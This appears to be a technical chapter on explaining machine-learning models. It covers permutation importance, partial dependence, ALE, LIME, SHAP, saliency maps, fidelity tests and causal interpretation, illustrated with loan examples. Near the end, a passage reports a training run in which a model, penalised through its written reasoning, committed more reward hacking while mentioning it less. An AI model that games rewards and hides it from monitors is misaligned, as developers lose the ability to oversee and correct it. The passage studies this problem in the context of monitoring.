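
1. Draw two independent tables, A and B, each with N random cases.
2. For each feature, make a copy of A in which that feature's column comes from B.
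3. Run the model on every table, which takes N(k + 2) runs for k features. With 1,000 cases and ten features, that is 12,000 runs.
4. For each feature, average the squared differences between the predictions for A and for the copy, and divide by twice the variance of the output.

In the currency example, half of the swaps reverse the prediction, so the average squared difference is 2 and the total index is 2/(2 × 1) = 1. This is almost the same calculation as permutation importance. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a perfect predictor and squared error, permutation importance is twice the total index before the division by Var(f).

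With independent inputs, an input's first-order index S is the variance of its partial dependence curve divided by the variance of the model's output, so a flat curve always means an index of 0. Puy and colleagues warn that variance can be a poor measure of uncertainty when a model's outputs are very lopsided or fall into separate clusters.

### Small changes and the whole range

Sobol indices are *global*, because all the inputs vary over their whole range. A *local* analysis measures how the prediction for one case responds to a small change in its inputs, usually with the gradient ∂f/∂xⱼ. Prieur (2021), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis, Part I*, notes that a local analysis takes little computation even for a model with many inputs.

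Suppose that a model outputs x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ can each take any value from −1 to 1. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, so it also ranges from −1 to 1. At the average case, where both inputs are 0, both gradients are 0 and the output seems not to depend on either input. Larger steps don't reveal the dependence either, because if x₂ stays at 0, x₁ can move from −1 to 1 without changing the output. An analyst who varies one input at a time from a single starting point will miss this interaction.

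Varying one input at a time is still common. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) reviewed 18 papers in economics and finance, 16 of which used nonlinear models. Eight of the 18 varied one input at a time, and only five contained a global sensitivity analysis. ICE curves also vary one input at a time, but avoid the worst of the problem because they start from every recorded case instead of one.

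Gradients are not very useful for trees and rule lists, whose predictions change in jumps. In the bank's three-rule list, lowering an applicant's debts from 60% to 59% of income doesn't change the decision, so the gradient is zero, even though lowering them to 50% may reverse it.

Global measures, however, can miss something that matters greatly to a few people. Suppose a network refuses everyone aged 81 and approves half of all other applicants based on their other features. Suppose also that one applicant in 1,000 is 81 and that age is independent of the other features. The total index for age is then about 0.002, so an analyst who ranks the features by this index would probably ignore age. A refused 81-year-old could discover the rule by having someone rerun her application with a different age.

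### Inputs that cannot exist

All of these methods become less reliable when features depend on each other. To find the partial dependence at a height of two metres in a hospital's records, for example, the analyst sets every patient's height to two metres, including the infants'. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes pregnant men as common as pregnant women. The model returns predictions for the two-metre infants and the pregnant men, but none of its training cases resembled them.

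In the currency example, suppose that everyone now borrows in the currency they earn, so that x₁x₂ is always 1 and everyone repays. A model that computes x₁x₂ and one that always predicts repayment then agree about every borrower. But the permutation importance of the income's currency is 2 in the first model and 0 in the second, and its partial dependence is 0 throughout in the first and 1 throughout in the second. These differences come entirely from the models' predictions for borrowers with mismatched currencies, and there are no such borrowers.

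Scholbeck and colleagues mention the possible defence that the model really would make those predictions. That is enough for an auditor who wants to know what would happen if a borrower with mismatched currencies applied, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the model treats present customers.

Hooker and Mentch measured the distortion in simulated data with ten features, where the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Permutation importance for random forests and neural networks ranked this pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. For linear models, the ranking matched the true weights. Hooker and Mentch attribute the error in forests to how trees make predictions in regions without training data. A tree's prediction for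 an impossible case is an average over training cases that may be very different from it, so shuffling a feature can change the prediction a lot even if the feature is irrelevant.

A model built from weighted sums can also make large errors on shuffled inputs if it includes interactions. Borgonovo and colleagues, including Rudin, fitted a linear regression with pairwise products to the Boston house prices. It had an R² of about 0.92 on test data. Shuffling one feature, on zoning, raised the average squared error by about 220, whereas guessing the average price for every house would give a total error of only about 84, the variance of the prices. When the team allowed only plausible combinations of features, the increase was 0.72. A random forest on the same data was much less affected, probably because its predictions are averages of prices in the training data and must stay within their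 range, while a product of two features can grow very large.

Selbæk and Hammer propose a test for this problem that takes little computation. An analyst multiplies each partial dependence curve by a weight and chooses the weights that best reproduce the model's predictions. If the features are independent, the best weights are all 1. If other weights do clearly better on held-out cases, the features probably depend on each other, although errors in the curves can also cause this.

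### Accumulated local effects

Apley's method of *accumulated local effects* (ALE) avoids most impossible inputs by changing each case only slightly. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, describes the procedure, here applied to height:

1. Divide the range of heights into intervals with about the same number of patients in each.
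2. Run the model twice for every patient, with the height set to the lower and then the upper edge of the patient's own interval. A child of 104 centimetres might get heights of 100 and 110.
3. Average the differences between the two predictions within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from the shortest interval to the tallest, and shift the curve so that it averages zero over the patients.

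As a formula, with interval k running from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ and containing nₖ patients,

ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, other features of i) − f(zₖ₋₁, other features of i)] − constant

The outer sum covers the intervals up to the one that contains v. The inner sum covers only the patients in interval k, so the calculation never assigns an infant a height of two metres.

Averaging the model's predictions for real patients near each height would be simpler and would also avoid impossible patients. But the curve would mix the effect of height with the effect of age, because tall patients are also older than infants. Step 2 keeps each patient's age the same in both runs, so subtracting one prediction from the other removes age's separate contribution.

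Apley tested the method on simulated data in which two inputs were nearly equal and the outcome was x₁ + x₂² plus noise. The neural networks predicted held-out cases about as well as the noise allowed, but over 50 repetitions, many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time. High test accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that partial dependence curves are accurate, because the test cases don't include the combinations of inputs that partial dependence relies on.

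ALE is also faster than partial dependence. For each feature, it needs two model runs per case, however many intervals there are. Partial dependence needs one run per case for every point on the curve, so a 50-point curve takes 25 times as many runs as ALE.

ALE has several drawbacks in return:

- It averages over cases, so it can hide interactions just as partial dependence does. With independent currencies, switching the income from euros to dollars changes the prediction by +2 for dollar loans and −2 for euro loans, and the average is 0.
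- It needs features that can change in small steps. A currency has only two values, so the smallest possible step already creates borrowers with mismatched currencies.
- The curve describes no single patient. Its slope at 60 centimetres comes from infants and its slope at 180 centimetres from adults, so the difference between those two heights is not a change that the model would predict for anyone.
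- The result depends on the number of intervals. Wide ones bring back unlikely combinations, and narrow ones contain few cases.

Interactions between correlated features also make an ALE curve hard to interpret. Take f = x₁x₂ again, but let both inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The partial dependence on x₁ is still zero everywhere, but Apley shows that the ALE curve is

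ALE(x₁) = ρ(x₁² − 1)

With ρ = 0.9, the U-shaped curve falls from 2.7 at x₁ = −2 to −0.9 at 0 and rises to 2.7 again at 2. When x₁ is high, x₂ is usually positive, so raising x₁ raises the product. When x₁ is low, x₂ is usually negative, so raising x₁ lowers the product. The U shape accurately describes small changes to typical cases, and the flat line is an accurate average over all combinations. Apley thinks it is unclear which is more meaningful and advises looking at the effect of the two features together.

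### Importance when features overlap

A similar remedy for permutation importance is to swap values only between similar cases, such as the heights of patients of the same age. Borgonovo and colleagues convert each feature to a normal scale according to its rank, predict it from the other features, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the result back to the original scale. If the converted features are jointly normal, the new cases are as realistic as the old ones.

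This creates a new problem, because a feature that others can predict has little left to shuffle. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, the correct value of the restricted importance for either of the paired features drops from 0.167 to 0.033 when their correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, though both still have a weight of 1. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, give the general formula for a weighted sum. If a feature has weight β, variance 1 and correlation ρ with one other feature, its total index before division by the output's variance is

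β²(1 − ρ²)

Two features with weights of 1 and a correlation of 0.95 between them each score about 0.10. An independent feature with a weight of 0.4 scores 0.16 and ranks above both.

Hooker and Mentch recommend restricted shuffling, or retraining the model without the feature, because they consider impossible inputs the greater danger. Zhu and Apley think underrating important features is just as bad. The choice depends on what the bank wants to know. A restricted score is useful for deciding whether to stop collecting a feature, because it measures how much of the feature's information the other features cannot replace. The same score could badly mislead an auditor checking whether a network uses age. If years of work almost duplicate age, the restricted score for age can be near zero even when the network relies heavily on it.

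Zhu and Apley designed a score to avoid both faults. They add up small changes along many separate paths through the data, which gives a collection of curves instead of one average. The variance of the whole collection is the feature's importance. In their tests, the rankings agreed closely with ordinary permutation importance when the model handled unfamiliar combinations well, and were more reliable when it did not. But small steps alone do not guarantee a correct ranking. Borgonovo and colleagues built two simpler scores from ALE, and one of them ranked the features wrongly in the simulation with correlated features.

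### Where reading and probing agree

For a GAM without pairwise terms, these experiments reproduce curves the reader can already see. If the analyst sets everyone's age to 40, the average prediction is the height of the age curve at 40 plus the average of all the other terms. That second average is the same whatever age the analyst picks, so partial dependence is the model's own age curve shifted up or down by a constant. The ICE curves are parallel copies of it, and ALE recovers it too. Correlated features don't distort the results, because moving from 40 to 41 changes the output by the same amount for every borrower, even one with an impossible combination of features.

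For yes/no outcomes, the curves are parallel on the log-odds scale but not on the probability scale. For example, adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a risk of 10% to about 15%, but a risk of 50% to about 62%.

Probing can also help people who already have a readable model. The EBM for bike rentals spreads the effect of the hour over one curve and seven maps, and partial dependence combines them into a single average curve. The ICE curves show how far individual days depart from that average. If a black box gives parallel ICE curves for a feature, the feature's effect is additive, at least over the cases tested, and one plot is enough to show it.

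Neither reading a model nor probing it can show which of two equally accurate models is right about a feature. In the earlier example where everyone started work at 18, two additive models agreed about every borrower but had opposite age curves, and partial dependence and ALE return the same two curves. To get them, the analyst has to change age while holding years of work fixed, which creates cases such as a 50-year-old with ten years of work. The two models disagree only about such people, and the bank has no records of any.

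## Explanations of single predictions and tests of their fidelity

When a network refuses an applicant, she may want to know how much each of her features counted in the decision. An ICE curve shows how her prediction would change with one feature, so she would need a separate curve for each. LIME and SHAP instead describe a single prediction with one number per feature. Like ICE curves, they work on any model.

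### LIME: a linear model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". A network's predictions may follow a complicated surface overall and still be close to a flat plane near any one applicant. LIME fits that plane:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the application by changing features at random.
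2. It runs the network on each copy.
3. It gives each copy z a weight that falls with its distance D from the real application x, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).
4. It fits a linear model g to the network's predictions f, using at most K features.

As a formula, LIME chooses the g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where Ω penalises complicated models, or in this case rules out any with more than K features. The weights of g are the explanation. For a text, the altered copies lack some of the words, and for a photograph they have some patches greyed out.

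The result depends on the width σ, which sets how close a copy must be to count. Suppose the network refuses everyone whose debts exceed 50% of income, and the applicant's debts are at 60%. LIME tries debts of 40%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 80%, and the network approves only the copy at 40%. With σ at 40 percentage points, the fitted line adds 0.23 to the predicted chance of refusal for every 10 points of debt. With σ at 10 it adds 0.07, and with σ at 5 the line is almost flat, because nearly all the weight falls on copies that the network also refuses. The same refusal can therefore seem to depend heavily on debt or not at all. The copies are also random, so a second run can give a different result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty.

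To test LIME's fidelity, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to models they could inspect directly. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify product reviews, and limited each model to ten words per review. LIME, also limited to ten words, found over 90% of the words the models used. This is good evidence that LIME can identify the relevant features of a simple model, but it doesn't show that the weights LIME assigns to them are right, or that it does as well on a neural network, where nobody knows the correct features.

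An approximate explanation can still reveal a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues studied a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, but it appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On a new collection of websites, the classifier was right only 57% of the time. A version trained without many of these words scored lower on the original test (89%) but higher on the websites (69%). The researchers could check the fault independently of LIME by deleting the words and measuring the effect.

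### SHAP: dividing up one prediction

LIME's weights need not add up to anything. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, divides a prediction exactly. It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a joint profit among the people who produced it. Write v(S) for the model's expected prediction when only the features in the set S are available, and M for the number of features. The contribution of feature i is

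φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The last bracket is what feature i adds to S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, so φᵢ is the average amount that i adds over all orders.

Suppose a model predicts default risk from two features, missed payments and debts. For one applicant, it predicts 0.2 given neither feature, 0.5 given only her missed payments, 0.3 given only her debts, and 0.8 given both.

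| Order | Missed payments add | Debts add |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, then debts | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Debts, then missed payments | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If a model predicts 0.8 for a case and its baseline prediction is 0.2, the features' contributions add up to the difference, 0.6. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive contributions that have this property and two others: a missing feature gets a contribution of zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features.

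These properties make the division fair in a certain sense, but it still loses information. Missed payments alone add 0.3, and debts alone add 0.1. The other 0.2 appears only when the model has both, and the formula splits it equally between them. A model that predicts 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 for the same four situations has no interaction, yet the contributions are again 0.4 and 0.2.

An exact calculation needs v(S) for every set, and 20 features have 1,048,576 of them. Kernel SHAP, a method from the same paper, samples some of the sets and fits a weighted linear model to the results, much as LIME does. The difference is in the weights. A set of s features gets the weight

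(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set of one or nine features counts 70 times as much as a set of five. Lundberg and Lee proved that these weights lead to the Shapley values and that LIME's usual ones don't.

### What replaces a missing feature

Most models cannot run with a blank in the application, so v(S) depends on what goes in the blanks. The *marginal* version fills them with values from borrowers chosen at random:

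v(S) = average of f(her values for S, other borrowers' values for the rest)

The *conditional* version uses only borrowers who share her values for S:

v(S) = average of f over borrowers who match her on S

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional version, then approximate it with the marginal version, which is easier to compute. The two are equal if the features are independent, but otherwise they can give quite different explanations.

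Suppose a network outputs an applicant's years of work, coded +1 for a long career and −1 for a short one, and ignores age, coded +1 for older and −1 for younger. Both values of each feature are equally common, and the correlation between the features is 0.9. The average output is 0, and the output for an older applicant with a long career is 1. In the marginal version, her years of work contribute 1 and her age contributes 0. In the conditional version, knowing only that she is older raises the expected output from 0 to 0.9, so age contributes 0.9/2 = 0.45 and years of work contribute the remaining 0.55.

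An auditor who asks whether the network uses the age column needs the marginal attribution, because the conditional attribution can credit a feature that has no effect on the output. The conditional attribution is closer to what an applicant needs if she asks how informative her age is about the network's decision, but it should not appear as the reason in a refusal letter.

The marginal version has the same weakness as partial dependence, because it runs the network on combinations of features that rarely occur. This also makes fraud possible, since a lender could build a model that detects such unlikely applications and uses age only when judging real ones. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which LIME and SHAP were vulnerable to this kind of manipulation.

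### Saliency maps and randomised networks

For an image classifier, a saliency map gives one number per pixel. The simplest kind shows the gradient, or how much the score for "husky" would change with a tiny change in each pixel. *SmoothGrad* averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the photograph. *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image x̄, such as a black one, to the real image x, and multiplies by the difference between them:

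(x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

*Grad-CAM* uses the gradient at a late layer, so its map is coarser. *Guided backpropagation* produces sharp outlines by discarding negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network.

People used to judge saliency maps largely by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used two tests to show why this is unreliable. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though it did no better than chance on new images. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both cases.

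The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same maps however many layers were random, and those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no learning. Integrated gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had become random, but the pattern of positive and negative values changed almost at once, a change that someone looking only at the outline would miss.

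Later researchers found that the test's results depend on its set-up. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained different networks to name one or the other. On these pictures guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. One likely reason for the earlier failure is that when a picture has a single object, even an edge detector highlights the part that matters. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unaltered produce different maps when the weights are randomised, but that some results depend on how one draws the random weights. The test remains in use, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). It can detect a map that does not depend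 on the network, but a map that changes with every weight can still highlight the wrong pixels.

### When explanations disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. The researchers then compared six methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP and four based on gradients) on reoffending records, German credit records, news articles and photographs.

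Among the 11 words that each method ranked highest in a news article, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. The average text had about 44 words, so two random rankings would match at a given position about 2% of the time. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked patches similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

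The reoffending records had only seven features, and two random choices of five out of seven overlap by 71% on average, so shared top features are weak evidence that two methods agree. The full rankings are more informative, and for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods they were negatively correlated for some defendants.

Some of this disagreement involves no error. Suppose a logistic regression gives missed payments a weight of 0.7, the average borrower has missed 0.5 payments, and an applicant has missed none. The gradient of the log-odds is +0.7, because another missed payment would raise her risk. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is the weight times the distance from the average, here 0.7 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.35, because her clean record makes her safer than average. Both values are correct, even though their signs differ. As this example would suggest, Krishna and colleagues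 found that the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the methods disagreed strongly across these two groups.

Explanation methods answer different questions, but this can't account for all of their disagreement, which was at least as strong for a neural network as for a logistic regression. Practitioners also had no good way to resolve the disagreement. In a follow-up survey, 86% of the answers amounted to an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or to not knowing what to do. One interviewee described two explanations of a loan refusal, in which a past bankruptcy counted for the refusal in one and against it in the other, and thought the prediction trustworthy given the first but not the second. Choosing explanations by their plausibility is risky, because a model may have learned something implausible.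 The pneumonia network really had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, and a doctor who kept only plausible explanations would have rejected the correct one.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often. That would reduce some confusion for analysts, but methods that agree can still both be wrong.

### What a list of contributions cannot guarantee

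Some of these problems follow from the form of the explanation, so better software will not remove them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues consider methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and an average or baseline prediction. It is linear if the contributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the contributions for each.

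Suppose someone sees the contributions for one applicant and wants to infer how the model behaves near her, for example whether paying off some debt would lower her predicted risk. The theorem shows that if the class of models is rich enough, no rule for drawing that inference can guarantee better results than random guessing.

A model with one feature is enough to see why. Five levels of debt, as a share of income, are equally common among a bank's borrowers, and two models predict these risks:

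| Debts | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

For an applicant at 60%, completeness requires the contribution of debt to be 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1 in both models. If she pays her debts down to 40%, her predicted risk falls to 0.3 in model A but rises to 0.7 in model B, so nobody could tell from the +0.1 which will happen.

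As the example shows, the theorem assumes that the class contains models that can behave in opposite ways near the applicant and compensate elsewhere, so that the average stays the same. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not. A bank could also rule out model B by requiring the predicted risk to rise with debt everywhere. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it shows that contributions can mislead people about a network, not that they do so for most networks. It doesn't cover LIME, which is not complete, although LIME has a separate problem with the choice of width.

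Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. Answering the applicant's question takes one extra run, with her debts set to 40%. The European Court has suggested that a company tell customers how different data would have changed the result, which the company can also find out by rerunning the model.

Other impossibility results concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one group of correlated features is enough to make contributions fail even for very simple functions, and recommends giving contributions to groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features. Suppose a bank retrains its model each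 month, and one version relies mainly on age while another, equally good, relies mainly on years of work. A faithful ranking must put age first for one version and years of work first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. The only way to avoid this conflict is to declare a tie, which makes the ranking incomplete.

A refused applicant wants to know about the model that refused her, so her explanation should change if the bank switches to a different model. Stability across models matters more to an analyst who hopes to learn about borrowers in general.

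### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Most tests of fidelity check one property at a time. In September 2026, Selbæk and Hammer published a more general test, based on the idea that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, a person should be able to predict the model's output from it. They automated the test and ran it on 13 real datasets, 9 synthetic ones and four kinds of black box: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines (which predict from a case's similarity to certain training cases).

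1. They tuned and trained the black box on three quarters of the data.
2. They computed explanations for training cases and turned them into one curve per feature. Partial dependence and ALE already produce curves. For SHAP, they sorted the cases into 20 bins by the value of a feature and averaged its contributions in each bin. For LIME, they first multiplied each weight by the feature's distance from its average.
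3. They predicted each new case by reading one value from each curve and adding these values to a constant.
4. They compared these predictions with the black box's own on the remaining quarter of the data, and repeated everything for 20 random splits.

The table gives the results for the real datasets. The second column of scores uses curves rescaled to improve the match, as in the researchers' test for related features. The AUC measures how well the summed curves, without rescaling, predict the actual outcomes. It applies only to the eight datasets with yes/no outcomes.

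| Predictor | R² with the black box | R² after rescaling the curves | AUC for actual outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | – | – | 0.917 |
| GAM with smooth curves (splines) | – | – | 0.900 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.895 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Linear model | – | – | 0.883 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | 0.845 |

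The scores reflect the content of the explanations. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, every method's R² with the black box became negative, a worse fit than always predicting the average.

Which method scored higher depended on whether the features were related. SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets, by 0.096 on average. On the five synthetic datasets with independent features, partial dependence won every time, by an average of 0.005. This was predictable, because partial dependence curves are the best additive summary of a model when the features are independent. Rescaling the curves cut SHAP's lead on real data to 0.018, so most of the lead came from capturing the size of the effects better, rather than their shape. LIME gained the most from rescaling, since its fitting procedure shrinks the weights. For tree models, the marginal and conditional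 versions of SHAP scored within 0.001 of each other after averaging over many people, though the choice between them can still change the explanation that one person receives.

Selbæk and Hammer also damaged explanations on purpose and checked whether six measures of quality, including their own, gave the original the better score. When the damage consisted of shuffling the curves, their measure did so 99.5% of the time and faithfulness correlation 99.8%. Three others did worse than the 50% expected from chance. Infidelity was right only 35% of the time, and two measures that reward explanations for concentrating on a few features were right less than 30% of the time.

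### Does this answer Rudin?

Selbæk and Hammer believe their results give some reason to doubt Rudin's advice to use a readable model. The black boxes were more accurate than the GAM, and the summed SHAP curves predicted the outcomes nearly as well as the GAM did. A bank could therefore keep the accuracy of the black box and learn about as much from its explanations as from a GAM.

The difference in accuracy is real but hard to generalise from. The four kinds of black box had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for the GAM, which means they ordered 17 more pairs correctly in every 1,000. The GAM had no pairwise terms, so an EBM might have closed part of the gap, but the best black box on each dataset probably did better than the average of the four. The eight datasets include heart disease and diabetes, but also spam, speech sounds and wine quality.

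The argument about explanations is weaker. If the bank only wants curves, the GAM's are slightly more accurate than SHAP's, and they are exactly what the GAM uses to make its predictions. The curves leave out interactions, which, according to Selbæk and Hammer, give the black box its extra accuracy. With an R² of about 0.80, the curves also leave about a fifth of the variation in the black box's predictions unexplained, the kind of gap between model and explanation that Rudin objects to.

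They reply that one can at least measure how far the explanations fall short, and they estimate that related features reduce R² by 1–2% for typical tabular data. That estimate comes from synthetic data with a correlation of 0.3. On their real datasets, rescaling raised the R² of partial dependence by 15%, from 0.702 to 0.805. A few badly distorted curves may account for much of that gain, and the researchers had already excluded one dataset on which partial dependence failed disastrously. Even so, an analyst should not assume that the loss will be as small as 2%.

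The test also doesn't assess explanations of single predictions, which are Rudin's main concern. When default depends on whether the income and the loan are in different currencies, SHAP attributes each borrower's result equally to the two currencies. Dollar income counts in favour of someone with a dollar loan and against someone with a euro loan. These contributions cancel when averaged over borrowers, so the test wouldn't reflect that SHAP is right about each borrower. It could also miss errors that cancel out. The fact that SHAP's contributions always add up to the prediction doesn't show that they are right. Selbæk and Hammer point out that invented contributions could add up to the same total.

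The study therefore supports using explained black boxes when someone wants an overall picture of a model and can accept a measured error. It gives little reassurance to a refused applicant, and Selbæk and Hammer agree that a fidelity score is not enough to tell whether people can audit or contest a decision.

### Models that explain themselves in words

A language model can explain its answer in sentences, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike a surrogate, this written reasoning is part of the computation, because the model uses it as input when producing the answer. But it may omit factors that influenced the answer, and it can include reasons that had no influence.

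The fidelity of a model's written reasoning matters to developers because they read it to catch *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by a shortcut they did not intend, such as writing a program that passes its tests without doing the job. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from its released models, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

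If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. The shortcuts the model mentioned fell from 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a drop of about 10%, even though the total rose by about a quarter.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, Google found that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore likely caused the change, although this compares only two runs. The result resembles Lipton's warning about explanations tuned to satisfy an audience, though here the tuning was unintended.

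Even without being trained to do so, a model that can control its written reasoning could leave a reason out. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores very highly on a benchmark of this ability, and that Google's models generally do better on it than OpenAI's. A high score is not evidence that a model does leave reasons out.

Google could measure silent shortcuts because they left traces in the solutions. A loan decision leaves no such trace, but a bank using a language model could change only the applicant's age and run the model again several times, since its answers can vary between runs. If the decisions change with age and the written reasons never mention it, the reasons are incomplete. If the decisions stay the same, the bank has ruled out age as a factor for this applicant but still has to test other details, such as her postcode.

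## When a model's responses reveal causes

When a bank lowers an applicant's debts by $1,000 on paper and reruns its network, it learns how the network responds, but not what would happen if she really paid off the $1,000. Someone who asks whether debt "matters" could mean any of three things:

- What makes the model's output change?
- What makes the outcome (default or repayment) change in the world?
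- Which parts inside the model produce its output?

Varying a model's inputs shows directly how its output changes, but researchers disagree about how much this reveals about causes in the world. *Null importance* (2026) treats feature importance as a family of questions whose answers depend on what the analyst means by relevance and is willing to assume. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises clinical researchers not to use partial dependence plots when they need causal answers. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, are less strict and set out conditions under which these plots do estimate a causal effect.

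### A feature that predicts default without causing it

A hypothetical bank has 1,000 past borrowers. Half had secure jobs, and 5% of them defaulted. The other half had insecure jobs, and 25% of them defaulted. The bank never asked about job security, but it recorded who had a monthly phone contract. Phone companies prefer customers with secure jobs, so 80% of the secure group had a contract and only 20% of the insecure group did. The contract itself has no effect on repayment.

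| | Secure job | Insecure job | All borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone contract | 20 of 400 default | 25 of 100 default | 45 of 500 default (9%) |
| No contract | 5 of 100 default | 100 of 400 default | 105 of 500 default (21%) |

If the phone contract is the model's only feature, its best predictions are a 9% risk of default with a contract and 21% without. Both figures would hold for held-out borrowers, and the partial dependence is the same. The risk is less than half as high with a contract, but the contract doesn't cause the difference. If the bank bought every borrower a contract, 150 of the 1,000 would still default, or 15%. The contract is a *proxy* for job security, which is a *confounder*, a common cause of the feature and the outcome.

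If the bank also records job security, an accurate model predicts 5% for secure jobs and 25% for insecure ones, with or without a contract. Setting everyone's contract to "yes" gives an average of 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 25% = 15%, and setting it to "no" also gives 15%. The curve is therefore flat, and it now correctly describes the contract's effect on the borrowers as well as on the model's predictions.

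### The back-door formula

Zhao and Hastie explain this with a result that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993. Let X be the feature of interest, C the other features and Y the outcome. Pearl writes do(X = v) for an outside action that sets X to v, as opposed to merely finding people whose X is already v. His *back-door adjustment* is

E[Y | do(X = v)] = Σ P(c) × E[Y | X = v, C = c]

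where the sum runs over all combinations c of the other features. Partial dependence also fixes X at v and averages over the other features as they occur in the data. If the model's predictions equal the true averages E[Y | X = v, C = c], the two formulas are identical.

The adjustment gives the causal effect if C meets the *back-door criterion*, which *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* states as two conditions:

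1. None of the features in C is an effect of X, direct or indirect.
2. C blocks every *back-door path*, meaning every chain of causal arrows between X and Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X.

In the bank's case, the back-door path runs from the phone contract back to job security and then forward to default, and holding job security fixed blocks it.

Adding more features does not always help. Suppose a bank approves people who have either a high income or a wealthy guarantor, and that the two are unrelated among applicants. Among approved borrowers, nearly everyone with a low income has a guarantor, so the two are related. Approval is a *collider*, a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed creates an association between them. A bank that trains a model only on approved loans holds approval fixed without noticing.

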